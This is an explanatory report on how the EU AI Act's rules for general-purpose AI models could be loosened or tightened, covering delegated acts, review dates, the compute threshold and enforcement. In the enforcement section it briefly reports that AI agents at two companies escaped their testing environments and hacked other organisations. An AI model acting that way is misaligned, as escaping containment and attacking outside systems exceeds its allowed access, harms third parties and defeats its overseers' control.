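# How the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models could be loosened or tightened

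## The rules for general-purpose AI models and who can change them

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products and services, and sets stricter rules for riskier ones. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build them into many products. The rules in this chapter depend on how capable a model is, and providers of the most capable models have extra duties.

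The first revision of the Act left those extra duties intact. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, contains 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act, and none of them changes Articles 51, 53 or 55, which hold the core of the rules for general-purpose models. But the law can be amended again, and a good deal can change without a new law, such as the figure used to decide which models count as the most capable, or the Commission's reading of key terms. This section describes how the duties could still become lighter or heavier, and who could start or stop each change.

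### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 applies to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters (the European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text). The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give this to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations under the Act. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect when rightsholders have opted out of data mining, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

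A provider is exempt from the two documentation duties if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models in the upper tier.

That upper tier consists of what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short. In the Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, a systemic risk is one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread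 at scale through the products that others build on the models. Article 55, whose opening the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* quotes, requires the providers of these models to do four further things:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
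- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development as well as from its release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

Article 55 is worded broadly and gives no figure for how much adversarial testing is enough or how far a provider must reduce a risk. Supporting documents, which are easier to revise than the law itself, therefore determine much of what the duties require in practice.

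The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to enter the upper tier. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. It also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Because no single test settles how capable a model is, the Act also sets a compute threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. A provider can contest this presumption. The Commission must adjust the thresholds when necessary to keep them in line with the state of the art, which can move the boundary between the tiers without changing the duties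 on either side.

### Supervision, the code of practice and fines

The AI Office supervises providers in both tiers. It is part of the European Commission and has no separate legal standing. The Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. National authorities enforce large parts of the rest of the Act, but only the Commission has competence over general-purpose models, as the European Parliament and Council restated in the omnibus. The Commission therefore enforces the duties, interprets them and proposes changes to them.

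The AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice, published in July 2025, to give providers a practical way to show that they comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and signing it is voluntary. On 1 August 2025 the Commission published its opinion that the code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to the CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses.

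However, the European Parliament and Council say in the omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect", since following one does not create a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that whoever follows a document also meets the law. Only a harmonised standard can create that presumption, and European standards bodies write those at the Commission's request. As of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that Parliament's research service keeps up to date. For now, providers can show compliance either by following the code or by making their own case.

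The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties. It can also fine one that ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, withholds access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with EUR 20 billion in turnover could be fined up to EUR 600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. When it sets the amount, it must consider any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or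 increase the fine. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with a further year for models already on the market when the duties began. Days before the powers took effect, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). By October it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in the summer, when AI agents at both companies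 got out of their testing environments and hacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January; the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests, but Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development.

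### The institutions and their legal instruments

Three institutions share the power to change these rules. The European Commission is the EU's executive, with one member from each of the 27 member states; it proposes EU laws and, in this field, enforces them as well. The European Parliament consists of members whom EU citizens elect directly. The Council of the European Union brings together ministers from the national governments. (The European Council, where heads of state and government meet, is a different body and passes no laws.)

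A law here means an act of the same rank as the AI Act. The Commission proposes it, and Parliament and the Council must both agree on the text, under what the EU treaties call the ordinary legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission for a proposal but cannot table one themselves. Once they have a proposal, they can rewrite it extensively. They added the chapter on general-purpose models this way when they changed the Commission's 2021 draft, according to the European Parliament's timeline. An amending law can alter anything in the Act, including Articles 53 and 55. It may deal with the AI Act alone, or the Commission may bundle changes to several laws into a single proposal, called an omnibus package.

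A delegated act is a narrower instrument that lets the Commission amend or supplement certain non-essential parts of the Act by itself. Parliament and the Council gave it this power, and either can block the result. Article 97, which the omnibus updated, lists every provision that grants this power. The few that apply to general-purpose models include Article 51(3), on the thresholds and benchmarks for classification, and Article 52(4), on the criteria by which the Commission designates systemic-risk models. They also include two paragraphs of Article 53, which let the Commission specify methods of measurement and update the annexes on what a provider's documentation must contain.

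Article 55 is not on that list, so the Commission cannot use a delegated act to remove or weaken any of the four extra duties, or to add a fifth. Those changes need the agreement of Parliament and the Council. The Commission can, however, use a delegated act to change the threshold, which can bring more models under the duties or release some from them.

An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law without changing its text. The Commission drafts it, and a committee of representatives from the member states reviews the draft and can stop it. Parliament has no veto. Article 101, for example, requires the Commission to use an implementing act to set the detailed procedure and safeguards for cases that may end in a fine. These rules don't change providers' obligations, but they affect how quickly and securely the Commission can punish a breach.

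Finally, guidance is the Commission's published view of what the law means. It does not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice has the final say, but it can still matter a lot to a company deciding whether the Act covers it. For example, the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises guidelines under which a firm that fine-tunes another company's model, meaning it trains the model further for its own purposes, takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The Commission could publish a stricter interpretation that covered more firms without any amendment to the Act, as long as the Act's text could support it.

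Besides using these general instruments, the Commission makes decisions about individual providers and models, for example when it designates a model as a systemic-risk model. The review clauses in the European Commission's *Article 112* also require the Commission to evaluate the Act at set dates and, where appropriate, propose amendments, but a review does not itself change any rule.

The Commission starts the process on nearly every route to changing the rules. The routes differ far more in who can block a change and how fundamental the change can be.

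| Route | Who starts it | Who can block it | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Article 112 | The Commission, by dates fixed in the Act | Nobody | Nothing directly; it can lead to a proposal for an amending law |
| Delegated act | The Commission | Parliament or the Council | The compute threshold, classification benchmarks, designation criteria and documentation requirements, but not the duties in Article 55 |
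| Implementing act | The Commission | The committee of member states | Uniform conditions for applying the Act, such as the procedure for fines |
| Guidelines | The Commission | No veto for Parliament or the Council; the Court of Justice can reject the interpretation | How the Commission interprets the Act, for example who counts as a provider |
| Code of practice | The AI Office, together with providers and other interested parties | No formal veto; the Commission can find a code inadequate, and providers can decline to sign | The accepted way of showing compliance with Articles 53 and 55 |
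| Decision on a single model | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel | The Court of Justice, if the provider challenges the decision | Whether that model is a systemic-risk model |
| Amending law, including an omnibus package | The Commission, with a proposal | Parliament or the Council, since both must agree | Any part of the Act, including Articles 53 and 55 |

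## The review dates written into the Act

Article 112 requires the Commission to review the AI Act on a fixed calendar, from yearly reviews of two lists to an assessment of enforcement in 2031. A review doesn't change any rules. The Commission gathers evidence and reports to Parliament and the Council, sometimes with a proposal for an amending law. Article 112 doesn't require a separate review of the systemic-risk duties in Article 55, and the first report that must cover them is the one on the whole Act, due by 2 August 2029. However, the Commission can act sooner, because Article 112(10) requires it to propose amendments whenever they are necessary.

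### Which reviews reach general-purpose models

Seven of the 13 paragraphs in the European Commission's text of Article 112 set a date or an interval. Most of the others deal with procedure, such as who must supply information. Paragraph 10 has no date and applies to the whole Act.

| Paragraph | Due | Subject | Does it reach general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112(1) | Every year | The banned practices in Article 5 and the high-risk uses in Annex III | No |
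| 112(2) | 2 August 2028, then every four years | New areas for the high-risk list, transparency rules for AI systems, supervision and governance | Possibly, under supervision and governance |
| 112(5) | 2 August 2028, once | The AI Office's powers and resources | Yes, since the AI Office supervises their providers |
| 112(6) | 2 August 2028, then every four years | Standards for developing general-purpose models energy-efficiently | Yes, but only on energy |
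| 112(7) | 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk | No |
| 112(3) | 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including the structure of enforcement | Yes, including Article 55 |
| 112(13) | 2 August 2031, once | Enforcement of the Act | Yes, on enforcement |
| 112(10) | No date | Any amendment that is necessary | Yes |

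The yearly review continues until the Commission's delegated powers under Article 97 end, and those powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The review does not cover the rules for models, though a new ban could affect a model developer's products.

The governance part of the 2028 report could cover the supervision of models, but this is not guaranteed. Article 112(4) lists points for specific attention in that report, including the resources of national authorities and the fines that member states impose. The list does not include the Commission's own fines on model providers under Article 101.

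The evaluation of the AI Office matters more, because the same duties constrain providers more when the office can check compliance. The Commission must examine whether the office has sufficient powers, and whether to upgrade it and give it more resources. In late September 2026 the office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also reported that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament (MEP), criticised enforcement as "not on the level" he would like.

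Only Article 112(6) mentions general-purpose models by name. It requires the Commission to report on progress towards energy-efficiency standards and to assess the need for further measures, including binding ones. That could eventually lead to a new duty for model providers, although it would concern energy rather than safety. There is little progress to assess so far, because the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. It had also postponed rules on how to estimate energy consumption, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). The same document listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission can therefore review a central part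 of the model rules even when Article 112 doesn't require it to.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a more specific review clause, which required an early review of the threshold above which platforms and search engines take on the strictest duties. Article 112 of the AI Act has no equivalent for the compute threshold. It requires the AI Office to develop a method for evaluating risk, but only for the banned practices, the high-risk list and the AI systems with transparency duties. The Commission will therefore have to decide for itself how to judge whether Article 55 works.

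Most of the narrower clauses lean towards stricter rules. In its 2028 reports, the Commission must consider adding areas to the high-risk list, strengthening the AI Office and introducing binding energy measures, but no paragraph specifically requires it to look for duties to remove. The 2029 review and paragraph 10 favour neither stricter nor looser rules. Paragraph 10 requires the Commission to consider, in particular, technological developments and the effects of AI on health, safety and fundamental rights. Competitiveness is not on that list, but the words "in particular" allow the Commission to consider it too.

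The slant in the review clauses' wording has had little effect so far. The first law to amend the Act mainly postponed and simplified obligations. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, before completing any review under Article 112.

### How the omnibus affected the calendar

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of that law, which does not amend Article 112. The review dates therefore remain as Parliament and the Council set them in 2024. However, the law does change how much experience the Commission will have by those dates.

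Most rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, two years before the first large batch of reports. Under the omnibus, the rules for the uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Commission's 2028 report on governance and the high-risk list is due the same day the last high-risk rules start to apply. By then the duties for general-purpose models will have applied for three years, and the Commission will have been able to enforce them for two. The Commission will have the most experience with these duties, which the 2028 report does not have to examine.

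The omnibus also partly anticipated the evaluation of the AI Office. A new paragraph in Article 64 requires the office to have adequate resources, and a recital (an explanatory passage without binding force) calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Both are subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure and neither gives a sum or a headcount, so it will still be an open question in 2028 whether the office has enough people.

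### The first yearly review

The Commission's first review under Article 112 did not concern general-purpose models, but it gives some idea of how later reviews may go. The report was due in August 2025. After missing that date, the Commission told the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky to expect it in April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). It came out on 20 May, more than nine months late.

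The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) applies separate tests to the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. A practice can be added to the first list only if it undermines EU values or fundamental rights and other EU laws do not already cover it. A new high-risk use must fall within one of the eight areas in Annex III and pose at least as much risk as the uses already there. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

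After a review, the Commission can change the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, but only an amending law can change the list of bans. Similarly, the Commission can change the compute threshold for models without an amending law, but not Article 55.

The Commission drew on three kinds of evidence. It first consulted the member states through the AI Board, a body of national representatives. Most of those present saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. They mainly argued that it was too early to tell, because nobody had yet enforced the bans. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to create or spread malware. The Commission thought other EU laws covered this risk well enough, but marked it for further monitoring.

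A public consultation in June and July 2025 received 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Just over 10% of respondents proposed further bans, and around 20% wanted additions to the high-risk list. The Commission counted people who left these questions blank as satisfied with the current lists, so the consultation is weak evidence that most respondents supported them.

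The third source was a database of AI incidents that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compiles mostly from media coverage. The Commission sorted 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 10% involved regulated products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission examined around 30% more closely. It acknowledged that many of the summaries were too short to classify with confidence. The data were also a year old when the report appeared.

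Through this work, the Commission found one potential gap, the lack of a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. On nearly everything else, it concluded that it needed more practical experience. It put several uses under observation, including chatbots that offer mental health support, and set the next assessment for 2026.

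The omnibus did add bans on such systems, and they have applied since 2 December 2026. But the report can't have caused that change. MEPs and governments were already pushing for explicit bans in March, when the Commission confirmed in its letter to Lagodinsky that the existing ones did not cover sexual deepfakes. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May, according to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a Portuguese government summary. The report came out 13 days later and still described the omnibus as under negotiation. The Commission's analysis may have helped through the letter. In the recital that explains the new bans, the lawmakers mention the duty to keep Article 5 under review and the widespread use of these systems, but they cite no findings from the report.

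### A review of another digital law

The Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest online platforms, went through its first review at about the same time, which produced an assessment of the law rather than an amendment to it. Agence Europe's *‘DMA’ fit for its time, says European Commission* (2026) reported that the Commission declared the law fit for purpose on 28 April 2026, after two years of implementation. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review*, the assessment also described continuing problems with implementation and enforcement, and considered whether to extend the rules to AI tools and cloud platforms.

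Lawmakers amended the AI Act, by contrast, three years before the first review of the whole Act was due. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they show that a law can stay unchanged after a review finds problems, and that lawmakers can amend a law without reviewing it first.

The review of the Digital Markets Act also drew an objection that applies to the AI Act. In *Making Enforcement Negotiable*, Küsters found that the Commission's overall enforcement activity under that law rose by 18% after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, while its formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%. Küsters argues that the Commission's review overlooked this shift. The fall in formal decisions can have several causes, and the figures alone do not prove that the Commission gave in to American pressure, but an enforcer may be reluctant to raise that question about itself. In 2028 the Commission will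 likewise evaluate the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Article 112(9) offers a partial safeguard by requiring the Commission to take into account the findings of Parliament, the Council, the AI Board and other relevant sources.

### A separate enforcement agency

Article 112 twice raises the possibility of moving enforcement out of the Commission. The 2029 report must assess whether the EU needs an agency to fix any shortcomings in enforcement, and the 2031 assessment covers the same question. An agency would decide how actively to investigate providers and which cases to pursue, so it could make the duties in Article 55 considerably lighter or heavier in practice without changing their wording.

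The main argument for an agency is independence. The Commission proposes laws and negotiates trade agreements, and it also supervises general-purpose model developers, many of them American. *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that the Commission cannot be both a political body and a credible watchdog. It cites Trump's threat in August 2025 to sanction EU officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. An agency independent of the Commission would be harder to use as a bargaining chip in a trade dispute.

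In September 2026, Kai Zenner, who heads Voss's office in Parliament, and the technology analyst Maria Koomen proposed a single Digital Enforcement Agency for the EU's main digital laws. Koomen said in Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) that more than 300 national and EU bodies now share the enforcement of three of these laws, and that many lack the staff, expertise or independence to act consistently. A central agency could also fine companies faster, according to the summary in MLex's *EU needs a new central agency to enforce its digital rules* (2026).

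The point about fragmentation is weak for general-purpose models, because the Commission already supervises all of their providers. The omnibus concentrated enforcement there further by giving the AI Office exclusive competence over many AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and over AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. An agency would have to take over a growing set of tasks from an office that has only just begun to use its powers.

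Moving enforcement from the Commission to an independent agency would be difficult now, because it requires a law and could unsettle a small group of specialists in the middle of their first cases. Court of Justice case law also limits how much discretion the EU institutions can give an agency, which makes it harder to delegate open-ended decisions such as whether a model poses a systemic risk. Bruegel (2026) compared three digital laws and recommended an independent agency for the Digital Services Act, but concluded that separating enforcement from the Commission "may be currently unsuitable" for the AI Act. The word "currently" leaves room for a different answer in 2029 or 2031, once the AI Office has a record to judge.

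### The 2029 report and the change of Commission

The report on the first review of the whole Act is due by 2 August 2029, which is awkward timing because European elections take place that June. The new Parliament will only just have convened, and the old Commission will still be in its last few months in office. After the 2024 elections, the new Commission did not start work until December.

The outgoing Commission could publish the report on time and attach a proposal, but the next Commission would have to defend that proposal in the negotiations and would be free to withdraw it. The outgoing Commission could also publish the report without a proposal, since Article 112(3) requires one only "where appropriate". It could report early, since the date is only a deadline, but it would then have less enforcement experience to draw on. If the report were instead delayed by as long as the first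 yearly review was, it would come out in May 2030, and the new Commission would write the conclusions.

The reports due in August 2028 leave slightly more time to legislate, since they come ten months before the elections. The omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, and lawmakers were hurrying to finish before the high-risk rules took effect. A proposal published with the 2028 reports would become law in April 2029 if it moved as fast. At a more ordinary pace, it would be left for the next Parliament to finish.

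The 2031 assessment comes at a better time, about two years into the next Commission's term, but Article 112(13) provides only for a proposal on how enforcement is structured and a possible agency. The second review of the whole Act is due in August 2033, again ten months before European elections. To propose changes to Article 55 at a more convenient time, the Commission can use Article 112(10) or its general right under the EU treaties to propose laws.

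## Changing the compute threshold by delegated act

If the Commission amends the compute threshold by delegated act under Article 51(3), the new figure takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold of 10^25. Because the objection period is short, the timing of a change depends mostly on when the Commission decides to start.

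### Whether the Commission has to act

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. "Shall" normally creates a duty in EU law. But the provision sets no date and no test for when an amendment is necessary, such as a number of models above the threshold, so the Commission has a lot of room to decide that one is not yet needed.

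A case about chemicals shows how much a deadline matters. A 2012 law on biocidal products, which kill or repel harmful organisms, required the Commission to adopt, by 13 December 2013, delegated acts setting scientific criteria for identifying substances that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, and Sweden sued it for failure to act. The General Court of the European Union, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled for Sweden in *By failing to adopt measures concerning the specification of scientific criteria* (2015) because the obligation was "clear, precise and unconditional". The court rejected the Commission's arguments that it needed an impact assessment first and that its draft criteria had met with heavy criticism.

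A government that sued over the compute threshold would have a harder case because it could not simply point to a missed deadline. It would have to prove that the threshold no longer reflected the state of the art, a technical question on which EU courts usually give the Commission some latitude. Parliament and the Council could have set a deadline for updating the threshold when they amended the Act in 2026. Their omnibus, whose text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 on overlaps between the high-risk rules and product laws, but it adds no such date to Article 51(3).

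The European Commission probably understates its obligation when it treats the power as an option. In its published questions and answers on general-purpose models, it wrote that it "may update the threshold" so that the threshold continues to single out the most advanced models. If the figure were plainly out of date, the Commission would find it hard to reconcile inaction with the Act's word "shall", and it could not lawfully refuse to act for an unrelated reason such as a trade dispute. Until then, it has wide discretion.

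The Commission has used that margin despite pressure from governments. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France, in a paper dated 20 January 2025, asked for a new threshold and updated criteria and indicators by the time the duties began to apply that August. By July, France and Germany were both pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission planned to brief the AI Board in September and preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of digital laws.

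Reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's internal priorities for 2026, but in April *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update. Tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months. The AI Board met again on 18 November, and the Commission's account of the meeting, as summarised by Uuk, does not mention the threshold.

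### Raising or lowering the figure

Article 51(3) does not specify whether to raise or lower the threshold, and the two technological developments it gives as examples support opposite changes. Algorithmic improvements let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes compute cheaper, which is a reason to raise it, because more developers can afford to train above the threshold and a model that exceeds it is less likely to be among the most advanced.

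*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives two further reasons for a higher threshold. Society may adapt to capabilities that once seemed dangerous, for example because other AI models help to defend against them. The regulator also has only enough staff to assess a limited number of models. The study recommends a threshold of 10^26, arguing that 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. It does not represent the Commission's position, and it acknowledges that its recommendation would likely have been different a year earlier.

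The argument about staff fits poorly with Article 51(3), whose only stated purpose is to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. If the Commission justified an increase by the AI Office's workload, it would invite a legal challenge. The increase would be easier to defend if the Commission showed that the most advanced models were trained with far more compute than the old threshold, even if workload were part of its motive.

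Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that adjusts itself, for instance one that stays at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The Commission would then not have to adopt a new act every time the technology advanced. However, Parliament and the Council could object only to the formula, not to later changes in the number. A provider's duties would also depend on its competitors' training runs, which most companies keep secret. Article 51(3) does not clearly allow or exclude such a formula.

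The power to supplement benchmarks and indicators could matter just as much. The Act specifies no benchmark or score for high-impact capabilities. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many results into a few underlying measures, to turn scores on existing benchmarks into a general measure of capability. A delegated act based on such a measure could cover a very capable model that took little compute to train.

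The Commission could therefore raise the compute threshold and add a benchmark in the same act, which would remove some models from scope and bring in others. Parliament and the Council would have to accept or reject the two changes together.

Article 51(3) refers to "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but paragraph 1 contains no number. This could plausibly mean that the Commission may set minimum scores for the benchmarks mentioned in paragraph 1. It is much less plausible that the Commission may rewrite the condition itself, so that high-impact capabilities no longer put a model in the upper tier.

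### From draft to entry into force

The AI Office would prepare the draft, and no deadline applies at this stage. Article 97 then requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before it adopts the act (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure* reproduces the article as amended). The experts advise but, unlike the committee for implementing acts, cannot stop a draft. Under a 2016 agreement between the institutions, Parliament and the Council receive the same documents as the national experts and can send their own experts to the meetings.

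The Commission normally also publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of public feedback. It held a similar consultation on a draft implementing act under the AI Act that covers model evaluations and fines, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

After this the Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If both confirm early that they won't object, the act can enter into force sooner. An objection requires a majority of all MEPs in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. If either objects, the act fails and the old threshold stays. The Commission can then drop the change or start again with a new draft.

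Neither the Parliament nor the Council can amend the delegated act. If the Commission set the threshold at 10^26 and the Parliament wanted 3 × 10^25, the Parliament could not substitute its own figure. Its best chance to influence the number would come before adoption, when it could tell the Commission what it would accept.

The following example assumes that the Commission starts in January 2027 and that nobody objects. The dates of the steps are illustrative, but the intervals between them follow the rules above.

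| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | The AI Office prepares a draft and consults national experts; the AI Board's next meeting is due in early March |
| 5 April to 3 May 2027 | The public can comment for four weeks |
| 1 June 2027 | The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council |
| 1 September 2027 | The period for objections ends, unless either institution has extended it |
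| 28 September 2027 | The act enters into force, 20 days after publication on 8 September |
| 1 December 2027 | The period for objections ends if either institution has extended it |
| 28 December 2027 | The act enters into force after an extension, 20 days after publication on 8 December |

The change would take about nine months without an extension and almost twelve with one. That is not much faster than the omnibus, which lawmakers passed unusually quickly. The delegated act's main advantage for the Commission is that the other institutions cannot rewrite it.

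Small differences in timing could matter in 2027, because providers have until 2 August that year to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act. If Parliament and the Council both said by 1 July that they would not object, a higher threshold could be in force by the end of July, before the deadline. Under the schedule above, it would take effect about eight weeks after the deadline, and the provider of an older model that it freed from the duties in Article 55 would have to meet them until then.

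### The other delegated powers over models

Article 52(4) empowers the Commission to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII, which it uses to designate individual models as systemic-risk models. The criteria include the model's size, the data and compute used to train it, its benchmark results and its reach. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could change that figure or add a different measure of reach. An external study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes such a measure, arguing that some risks, such as those from a model's biases, grow with the number of people who use the model.

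New criteria would change whom the Commission can designate, but not the compute-based presumption. They do not appear to be urgent for the Commission. According to LexisNexis, the Commission gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria, among other items, in an internal note for 2026.

The Commission has two further powers over documentation. Under Article 53(5), it can lay down methods for measuring what providers must document, in particular training compute and energy consumption. Article 53(6) lets it amend Annexes XI and XII, which list the information that providers must prepare for the authorities and for companies that build on their models. Annex XI has a separate part for systemic-risk models, covering their evaluations and adversarial testing. The Commission could therefore ask for more or less detail about a provider's safety tests, although Article 55 would still require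 the provider to carry them out.

A measurement method could also matter for models close to the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate training compute: from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the model's architecture and training data. The results can differ, and no standard method yet covers all types of model. An act under Article 53(5) would formally apply only to documentation, but a provider that reported 1.1 × 10^25 operations under an official method would struggle to argue that its model was below the threshold.

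All three provisions state that the Commission "is empowered" to act. Unlike Article 51(3), they impose no duty to do so.

### How far a delegated act can go

The main limit comes from Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the two main EU treaties. It allows lawmakers to delegate only the power to supplement or amend non-essential elements of a law. Parliament and the Council therefore could not let the Commission repeal or rewrite the core duties in Article 55 of the AI Act by adding that article to the list in Article 97.

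The leading case on what counts as essential concerned border patrols at sea. In 2010 the Council used a simplified procedure to add rules on surveillance and on how border guards should treat the ships and people they intercepted. Parliament sued, and the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Council's decision in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012). A note by the Council of the European Union's legal service, *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (2012), confirms the annulment. The court held that rules which require political choices belong in legislation, and that judges must decide what is essential on objective grounds, without treating the lawmakers' own view as decisive.

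A dispute over car emissions is a closer parallel to the compute threshold because it also concerned a numerical limit. The EU's Euro 6 standard limits a car's nitrogen oxide emissions to, for example, 80 milligrams per kilometre. When the Commission introduced road tests, it allowed 168 milligrams for a transitional period and 120 after that, citing statistical and technical uncertainties. The Greens tried to block the measure in Parliament in 2016 but did not reach the required majority, according to Greens/EFA's *Ruling stops license to pollute*. The cities of Paris, Brussels and Madrid then took the Commission to court.

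The cities won at first. In 2018 the General Court of the European Union held that the Euro 6 limits were an essential element that the Commission had no power to amend, according to *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018). It added that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, this one was so large that nobody could tell from the tests whether a car met the standard. In January 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside that judgment and dismissed the cities' case because the measure did not directly concern them (*The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). The higher court therefore left open whether a numerical limit can be an essential element.

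The comparison also has a weakness. In the emissions case, the Commission used its power over test procedures to relax a limit that lawmakers had fixed. In the AI Act, lawmakers explicitly gave the Commission the power to change the compute threshold, so a challenge would have to be about how far the Commission had moved it.

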